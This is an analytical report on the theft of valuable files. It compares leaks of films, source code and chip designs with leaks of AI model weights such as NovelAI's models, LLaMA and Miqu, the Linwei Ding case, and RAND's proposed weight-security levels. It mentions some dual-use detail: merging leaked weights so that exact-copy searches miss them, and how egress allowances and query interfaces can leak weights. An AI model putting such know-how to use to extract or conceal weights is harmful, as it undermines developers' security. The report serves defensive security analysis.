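The thefts in this history rarely produced a full replacement for a product. When they did, either the file worked without help from its owner or the thief already had whatever else was needed. These two conditions are a better guide to the danger than the file's size or the number of people who downloaded it. It is not publicly known what became of the designs stolen from NXP and the Taiwanese chip firms.

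### Whether any recall succeeded

No owner in these cases is known to have recovered every copy of a file after it became public. Microsoft made one of the most determined attempts in 2004, when it sent letters and warnings to downloaders, but code for Windows NT and Windows 2000 was in the collection that appeared on 4chan in 2020.

Leaked files are nearly impossible to recall from a file-sharing network because everyone who downloads them can also pass them on. More than 400 computers were already sharing Samsung's 190 GB when ITPro's *Nvidia hackers leak 190GB of data allegedly stolen from Samsung* reported the leak. To recall the files, Samsung would have had to find all of those computers, as well as anyone who had copied the files and stopped sharing.

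Takedowns probably still reduce the number of people who come across a file by chance. That matters for a film, where each additional viewer may mean a lost ticket sale, but much less for secrets that only a few skilled people can use, since those people will search harder for the file.

An owner has a better chance of containing a stolen file when the only people who hold it are a few whom the owner can identify. Investigators found TSMC's secrets in one company's cloud storage, and a court could order that company to delete them. Even then, the owner would have to trust that nobody had made another copy.

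Owners of stolen keys can sometimes make the stolen copy useless by issuing a new key, which owners of other stolen files cannot do. GitHub did this as a precaution. It works only if every device accepts the change, which is why MSI's keys are so much harder to deal with.

Paying a thief to delete the files is the least reliable method. In February 2024, police from several countries seized servers from LockBit, one of the largest extortion groups. Britain's National Crime Agency said that some of the stolen data on the servers belonged to victims who had paid.

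## Model weights and code that AI companies have already lost

The weights of at least three AI models have leaked since 2022, and outsiders were running each one within days. All three models had far fewer than a trillion parameters. AI companies have also lost source code and technical documents, much as other software companies and chip makers have.

### NovelAI's image models

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures, run by the American company Anlatan. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. According to the company, someone broke into its GitHub account and other repositories three days later and took source code. Anonymous users soon shared the code and the image models' weights online. People who downloaded the first batch said it was about 52 GB.

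The NovelAI leak is the only one of the three known to have begun with a break-in. Its closest precedent is the theft of GitHub's own repositories, but the NovelAI thief also got the model weights, apparently because the company kept them within reach of the same intrusion.

NovelAI had built its models on Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone can download. Such a model has about 1 billion parameters, which take up 4 GB at 32 bits each. Hobbyists were already running Stable Diffusion on home computers, and their programs needed only small changes to run NovelAI's version. The developer of the most popular program added the missing features within about two days.

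Hobbyists also merged the leaked models with others. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of each parameter:

new value = 0.7 × value in the leaked model + 0.3 × value in another model

Merging NovelAI's model with another works when both descend from the same original, as many models based on Stable Diffusion do. It takes minutes because it requires no training. The merged file contains NovelAI's work but doesn't match any file NovelAI made, so a search for exact copies would miss it.

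Anlatan tried to get the leaked files removed from the large hosting sites. A user's post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes a copyright complaint that the company sent to Google on 12 November 2022. The complaint was about someone using an online notebook, a page that runs code on Google's computers, to distribute the weights. Later that month Anlatan sent a notice to GitHub, which contacted the owners of the affected repositories before disabling anything, so that they could make changes or object (GitHub, 2022). Anlatan sent these notices five weeks or more after the theft, and they could not remove copies on people's own computers.

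### Meta's LLaMA

In late February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. According to CyberScoop, Meta said it would approve applicants case by case.

About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that the user released two models, with 7 and 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the link led to the entire package, which also included models with 13 and 33 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, all four models would total about 236 GB, and the two that Tech Newsday lists would total 144 GB.

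The size of the files did nothing to prevent the leak, because Meta itself sent them to approved researchers, and an egress limit doesn't stop a transfer that the owner has authorised.

Other people were running LLaMA almost immediately. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had the smallest model working on 4 March, a day or two after the link appeared, using about 22 GB of graphics card memory. On 10 March a programmer published software that could run a compressed version on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the smallest model that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. The researchers could have obtained the weights from Meta legitimately, so not all of the early work on LLaMA depended on the leak.

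According to VICE, Meta's model was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Someone proposed adding the download link to Meta's page on GitHub. Meta later had GitHub take down a tool for downloading the weights, but the files kept circulating.

The researchers who received Meta's files are most like the universities and companies that received Windows source code. Meta could set conditions for the researchers, but it had no control over their computers. Having more recipients also made a leak more likely. If, for illustration, 1,000 people received the files and each had a 0.1 percent chance of passing them on, Nevo's calculation for employees would give a 63 percent chance of a leak.

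The leak's cost to Meta is hard to estimate. The company did not sell access to LLaMA, and in July 2023 it released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses.

### Mistral's Miqu

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. Some people thought Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company often released models with little explanation. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", in a post that VentureBeat quotes.

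Mensch said the model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was "quantised", or compressed to fewer bits per parameter. The model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, but only about 44 GB at 5 bits each.

The compressed copy still worked well. The Decoder reports that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most early tests by users, and that only GPT-4 did better in one benchmark. The tests were informal, but they fit the view that a thief can shrink a model considerably before it loses most of its value. Within days, a user converted the files back to a 16-bit format, which could not restore the lost precision but made further training easier. Modified versions soon followed.

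Mensch also said the leaked copy was watermarked. The watermark may have helped Mistral find the customer, though Mensch did not explain how it worked or say whether it had identified anyone. Mistral did not publicly name the customer. Mensch's reply on the model's Hugging Face page only suggested giving Mistral credit, so the company seems to have made little effort to recall the files.

The customer resembles a film vendor that holds a complete marked copy of a film before its release.

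| Model | How it leaked | Size | First use by outsiders | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models, 2022 | Break-in to repositories | About 52 GB in the first batch, according to downloaders | Within days | Theft of source code from GitHub |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone posted files meant for approved researchers | About 236 GB for all four models (calculated) | A day or two | Windows code shared with universities and partners |
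| Miqu, 2024 | Employee of an early customer | About 44 GB at 5 bits (calculated) | Within days | Film leaked by a vendor |

None of the three owners is known to have recovered every copy. People started using these weights faster than they built Windows from leaked source code, because weights are a finished product and free software for running similar models already existed. The models were also small enough to run on home computers or rented machines, whereas a frontier model requires much more computing power.

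### Code that AI companies lost

The attack on TanStack in May 2026, which led to the theft of GitHub's code, also reached Mistral. In its security notice, Mistral (2026) traces the incident to one developer's device. The attackers published malicious versions of the packages that customers' programs use to connect to Mistral's models. One set did nothing because it referred to a file that didn't exist, but another collected credentials from Linux computers. Mistral removed each version within about three hours.

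The notice reports no impact on Mistral's infrastructure and does not mention stolen code. But Mistral told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a code management system, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, users' data or research environments.

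TeamPCP claimed to have much more. It offered about 450 repositories (5 GB) for $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists names from the sale post that suggest code for training and running models, but the post included no samples, and nobody had verified the claim.

OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, states as fact that all 450 repositories were stolen and adds that they contained training data. TechRadar describes the offer as code used for training, not training data. The claimed 5 GB also leaves little room for weights. Even if all of it were weights stored at 4 bits each, it would hold only 10 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as Mistral Large 4 has.

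In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of its own source code through a packaging error. The code was for Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers have Claude models do work on their computers. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) notes that the code also revealed internal plans. Anthropic had copies removed from GitHub, which caused a second controversy, but other people had already started to publish their own versions. CPO Magazine warned that attackers could search the code for flaws, though users' information seemed to be safe.

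Half a million lines of code take up roughly 20 MB, about a hundred-thousandth of the size of a 2 TB model. Claude Code also depends on a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, so the leaked program did not give anyone a copy of Claude. The leaked code of *Grand Theft Auto V* similarly came without Rockstar's online servers. The mistake is closer to the link that Microsoft's AI researchers published, since neither required an intruder.

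The AI music company Suno confirmed a "limited security incident" that it identified in November 2025. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that the code described how Suno had collected millions of songs to train its models. Suno said the incident mainly involved outdated code that it no longer used. Such code may be worthless to a competitor, but it can still interest musicians who object to how Suno obtained its training data. As with Sony's emails, what the files reveal may do more harm than their loss.

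### Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

One employee carried out the best-documented theft from a frontier AI developer. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of the chips work together as a supercomputer. The department's account of the stolen secrets does not mention model weights.

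Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number of files at more than 500, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the expanded 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. Either way, the volume of data was small. At 5,000 characters per page, 2,000 pages of text would be about 10 MB.

While working for Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his badge at a Google office while he was in China to make it look like he was at work.

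According to the original indictment, from March 2024, Ding copied the contents of Google's files into new documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. In December 2023 Google noticed a later upload and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Within days he downloaded the files he had uploaded earlier to his own computer, and less than two weeks after that he resigned.

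Google found Ding's uploads of 2022 and 2023 only after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload. The Wire China reports that Google passed its findings to the FBI within days and that officers searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024.

Google could reconstruct what he had done from its logs, so this is another theft that the victim recorded but did not recognise. Uploading the files to Google's own cloud service may have helped to hide the theft, because such uploads do not look unusual at Google. A few megabytes a year would also pass under any practical egress limit, so the case does not show that an employee could move terabytes the same way.

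In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The jurors deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

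In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He upheld the trade secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

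Prosecutors wanted nearly six years in prison for Ding, the former Google engineer, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000. Chhabria also fined him, but reports differ on the amount. NDTV Profit gives $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500.

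The sentence is much shorter than the ten years a Taiwanese court gave Chen Li-ming for obtaining TSMC's secrets. The two courts applied different laws, so the difference is weak evidence of which theft was worse. But a potential thief at an American AI company could conclude that the legal risk is modest if prosecutors can't prove a link to a foreign government.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require proof at a criminal trial, so they don't reverse the judge's finding about espionage.

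### No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model

As of early December 2026, no developer, court or government is known to have confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own servers or a partner's.

The copying that US agencies have publicly described is distillation, in which a company sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies accused six AI firms based in China of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way. Anthropic had made a similar accusation earlier in the year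 and said the firms used networks of accounts.

Competitors can distill a model instead of stealing its weights, which might partly explain the lack of reported thefts. Distillation is a weaker substitute for someone who wants the whole model or wants to use it without the developer's knowledge.

A theft could also have gone undiscovered, as the intrusion at NXP did for more than two years, or the owner might know about it and have kept it secret. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, which learned of the intrusion from The New York Times in July 2024. There is no report that the intruder reached any weights.

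How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become known. Let p be the chance, before considering the public record, that a theft has happened, and q the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If nothing is public, the remaining chance is:

p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p × q)

If p, the prior chance that the weights were stolen, is 20 percent and q, the chance that a theft would become public, is 25 percent, the lack of public reports lowers the estimate only to about 16 percent. If q is 90 percent, the estimate falls to about 2 percent. These values are illustrative, but the higher q suits a thief who posts the weights on a message board, as happened with LLaMA, while the lower q is more realistic for a spy who keeps them.

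## Where the comparison with model weights holds and where it fails

Films, source code and chip designs each share some properties with model weights, so the lessons of those thefts apply only in part. The biggest difference is that most people who work with an AI model need only its answers, not the weights themselves, whereas programmers have to read the code and editors have to watch the film.

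### Property by property

| | Film | Source code | Chip design | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who on the staff needs the complete file? | Editors and sound staff | Many programmers need most of it | Design engineers, often in parts | Few people, but all systems that train or run the model |
| Which outsiders hold it? | Dubbing studios, disc plants, reviewers | Some partners, as with Windows | The foundry, for the layout | Cloud companies, and customers who run the model themselves |
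| Is part of it useful? | Yes, even one scene | Yes, especially a password or a flaw | Yes, to a rival's engineers | Usually not, with possible exceptions |
| Does it work without the owner's help? | Yes | Often only with build tools or the owner's servers | Only with a foundry | Yes, on suitable chips |
| How fast does it lose value? | Mostly within months of release | Slowly, since some code stays in use for decades | Over a few product generations | As better models appear, but more slowly for misuse |
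| Can the owner trace a leaked copy? | Often, with a forensic watermark | Sometimes, from stray files | Sometimes, from references to a partner | Perhaps, with a watermark |

Model weights, like a finished film, can be used without the owner's involvement. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that a developer can't enforce its safeguards on every copy other people hold. The warning is about models that anyone may download, but it also applies to stolen ones.

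A thief may not need the whole file. Many models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each answer uses only some parts of the network. RAND warned in 2024 that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities, but doubted that 1 percent would be of much use. Nobody seems to have tested how much a thief would need, so an owner shouldn't assume that a partial theft is harmless.

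How quickly stolen weights lose value depends on what the thief wants. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that a stolen model could still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the thief wants to do harm with the model, it matters little that the developer has a better one a few months later. The risk from a leaked film falls after its premiere, but there is no such date for a dangerous model.

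Weights resemble films most closely in how copies can be traced. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records when and where a copy was made, in a 128-bit code spread across randomly chosen numbers in one layer of the model. Adding it took a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip, and the code was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, since the same researchers used 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many, to repair one of their compressed models. They did not report whether the watermark survives heavy compression.

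As with a film, the owner needs the file to read the mark. The model's answers don't contain it, so the owner can't check for it by querying the stolen model, even if the thief lets the public use it.

### Keeping the file away from most of the staff

RAND considered five settings where a developer must protect weights: training, research, use inside the company, a public service, and a customer's premises. When a model is used inside the company or through a public service, people send questions and read answers while programs handle the weights. An engineer who builds an app around the model never has to open the weight file. An AI company can therefore avoid the broad read access that is common with source code.

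The first step is to have few copies. At the second of RAND's five security levels, a company keeps weights on servers, never on laptops. Researchers may still copy them between servers, and the company has to check its network for copies that break the rules. At the third level, the weights are in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't simply add another.

This would have made a difference in a theft like GitHub's, because a poisoned extension on an engineer's laptop would have no weights to copy. It could still steal the engineer's credential, but if that credential only allows querying the model, the thief gains little more access than a paying customer has.

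For people who need more than answers, RAND describes several kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What the user can do | What keeps the weights in | Most people RAND would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved commands | Ask questions or adjust the model through fixed functions | The functions never return the weights | No number for questions, trusted researchers for adjustments |
| Limited output | Run any program on the weights | Only a little data can come out | 100 |
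| Isolated room | Run any program and see all its output | No network, and no storage devices in or out | 50 |
| Copying | Make a complete new copy | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy | 20 |

Approved commands are harder to design than they look. If a function returns a single parameter, a user can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. Even ordinary questions can reveal a little about the weights. Brown and colleagues mention an experiment in which other researchers recovered the exact final layer of a model using only the access that customers have. One layer is far from a working model, but the experiment shows that an interface can leak weights its designers meant to protect.

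How well the limited-output option protects the weights depends heavily on how many people have access. RAND suggests a monthly allowance of 1 GB per researcher. A 2.1 TB model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up about 525 GB, so one dishonest researcher would need almost 44 years to steal it. But RAND's example allows 50 such accounts, and an intruder who controlled all of them could finish in ten and a half months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights per year, which is 21 GB for this model, but 50 full allowances add up to 600 GB a year. A company would therefore have to cap the total as well as each researcher's output.

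Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights to 20 lowers the risk of a leak but leaves it substantial. If each has a 2 percent chance of leaking them, as in Nevo's example, the chance of at least one leak is 33 percent. If making a copy requires two people willing to leak the weights, the chance falls to 6 percent, so the approval rule matters at least as much as the number of people with access.

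RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that nobody can secure the weights unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary or impractical. The dispute matters less when there are good interfaces, because people who lose access to the weights can still do most of their work.

### Encrypting weights while the model runs

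Disk encryption stops protecting weights once a computer decrypts them to run the model. An administrator, or an intruder with administrator access, might then read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor creates a key inside a protected area and decrypts the weights only there. The processor runs only programs that the company has checked and signed, and those programs can send out the model's answers but not the weights or the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips.

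This hardware protection still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate main processor for part of their protection, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products can withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also extract the weights by combining several permitted operations. Chip makers need years to add security features, so an AI company can't quickly fix these problems by itself.

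Source code has no close equivalent, because programmers have to read it to change it. Films are closer, since a cinema can play an encrypted film without giving its staff a usable file. But the audience can record the whole film, while a model's users see only its answers, not its weights.

### Who still needs the weights themselves

RAND's argument is stronger for people who use a finished model than for those who build or study one. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, examine its weights and internal calculations directly. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for this work, and for finding faults, break RAND's rules by giving the user full access to the weights.

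Thiergart and colleagues accept that training, further training and interpretability all need direct access to the weights. They would move this work into the closed-off enclaves, where every program has to be tested and signed before it runs. That is reasonable for finished software, but it could slow research badly, because someone studying a model may change a small program many times in an afternoon and each version would need review. A company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to make exceptions.

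Training also creates many copies. Developers regularly save the unfinished weights, in files called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. If a company kept 100 checkpoints of a 2.1 TB model, the weights alone would fill 210 TB. Early checkpoints are worth little, but one from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model. A rule that protects only the official copy would leave these late checkpoints unprotected.

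The comparison with film vendors works best for outside organisations that hold the weights. At its third security level, RAND would give no outside service access to the weights and would keep them on machines not shared with any other organisation. It suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet the requirements of the fourth level. Yet cloud companies normally need the weights to host a model, and customers who run it on their own premises also hold a copy, as the customer behind the Miqu leak did. Confidential computing might let both run the model without reading the weights, but until it works reliably, the developer depends on their security much as a studio depends on a dubbing company's.

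Finally, someone has to be able to repair the system when it fails at night. But if an administrator can skip the approval rule in an emergency, so can a thief with that administrator's credentials. RAND warns against such shortcuts, including features in some software that let an engineer force a change through. At the fourth level, it would make changes to the programs that control access wait at least 24 hours, so that a thief who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. At the fifth level, it puts security ahead of keeping the service running. This may be the hardest rule to keep, because few companies with paying customers would choose a long outage over a quick exception.

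### What AI companies say about access

AI companies have published little about who can access their weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that access to the weights required approval from two people and that it had begun to limit outbound data. It said these measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

Five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had warned its leaders about lax security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to a Reuters investigation carried in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Anyone with access to OpenAI's shared code store could see the technical details of many projects. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian report on the same investigation, OpenAI responded that the code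 store does not contain the model weights and that the company's most sensitive projects are in separate systems with restricted access.

If that is right, OpenAI already treats its weights differently from its code, as RAND recommends. But neither company's statement gives the number of people who can read or copy the weights, or covers emergency access, and outsiders can't check either statement.

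Security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests they take the threats it describes seriously, though according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. One of the Reuters sources said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. That would be a large investment and a sign that the company thought its existing protection was inadequate.

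### What stays widely shared

Securing a model's weights does little to protect the ideas behind them. RAND's 2026 report on "algorithmic insights" covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain per year.

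These ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company can't move them to a few guarded servers. The most valuable ones may also be small. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone could have given that mechanism away in a casual conversation. An audio recorder might also pick up an idea like that, though not a model's trillion parameters, and in October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

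The thefts of source code and chip recipes are therefore a much better guide to the loss of insights than to the loss of weights. As with insights, many employees need the material, a small part can be valuable, and a thief can often take it unnoticed. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto argued that AI secrets are easier to exploit than chip secrets because they are code, so the thief doesn't have to build hardware.

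RAND partly disagrees in its later report. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers, whereas stolen weights work immediately. But a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, so a well-equipped rival might prefer it, and a group that can't train a large model would want the weights.

RAND mainly recommends dividing the ideas among separate teams, so that no employee knows all of them. This has a drawback that central storage of weights doesn't have, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. RAND based this recommendation on a workshop with 20 experts and follow-up interviews, not on a trial at an AI company.

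### What thefts by criminals can show about a state

Most of the known thieves were criminals, and some were teenagers. If a loose group could obtain Samsung's source code, a capable intelligence service could probably do the same to a company with similar defences. RAND assumes this in its scale of attackers, where each category has all the abilities of the ones below it. The public record therefore gives a lower bound on what a state can do.

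A history of thefts by criminals doesn't show how much more a state can do. RAND gave eight of its 38 attack methods the lowest score for every type of attacker up to criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher scores for state operations, so such a history would contain few examples of those eight.

States can also collect software flaws in ways that criminals can't. Nevo says China requires researchers and companies with a presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. In the SolarWinds campaign, the attackers planted a hidden way into 18,000 organisations but chose just over 200 to exploit, whereas an extortion group would have had little reason to leave the rest alone.

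The public record also understates the share of thefts committed by spies, because their thefts are less likely to become public than those of extortionists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extortionists commit 80 thefts and spies commit 20, and that 90 percent of the extortionists' thefts become public but only 5 percent of the spies' do. The public would know of 72 thefts by extortionists and one by a spy. Someone who counted the known cases would put the spies' share at about 1 percent instead of 20 percent, and would also conclude that thieves usually announce themselves.

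RAND warns that an analysis based only on detected operations will systematically underestimate advanced attacks, and that most such operations last for years before anyone discovers them. Companies also rarely publicise failed attacks, which biases the record in the other direction. The known thefts are good evidence that certain methods can work, but we can't use them to estimate how often those methods succeed.

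None of the earlier victims is known to have protected its stolen files the way RAND proposes for weights, with a few central copies, no general read access and a hardware limit on outbound data. Sony's films were on a network that an intruder could reach from an office computer, and a GitHub employee could copy thousands of repositories. The ease of these thefts is a reason to build the defences RAND proposes, but it is little evidence of how well they would work.

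Experts disagree on this too. Some of the people RAND interviewed thought its third security level would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model against such states was not yet feasible.

The third level best matches the thieves in the public record. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security measures for this level, aimed at organised crime and insiders, which RAND thinks a company could introduce in six to 12 months. The measures would cover many of the methods used in the earlier thefts, but they are a proposal and nobody has measured their effect.

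A company would learn more from testing its defences directly than from another list of thefts. RAND recommends hiring skilled outside attackers, paying them well, and giving them the system's design and an employee's credentials. If they failed to get the weights out, the company would have evidence that its own defences can stop attackers of that ability. Even the best hired team would lack some of a state's tools, so this would be weaker evidence that the company could stop spies than that it could stop criminals.
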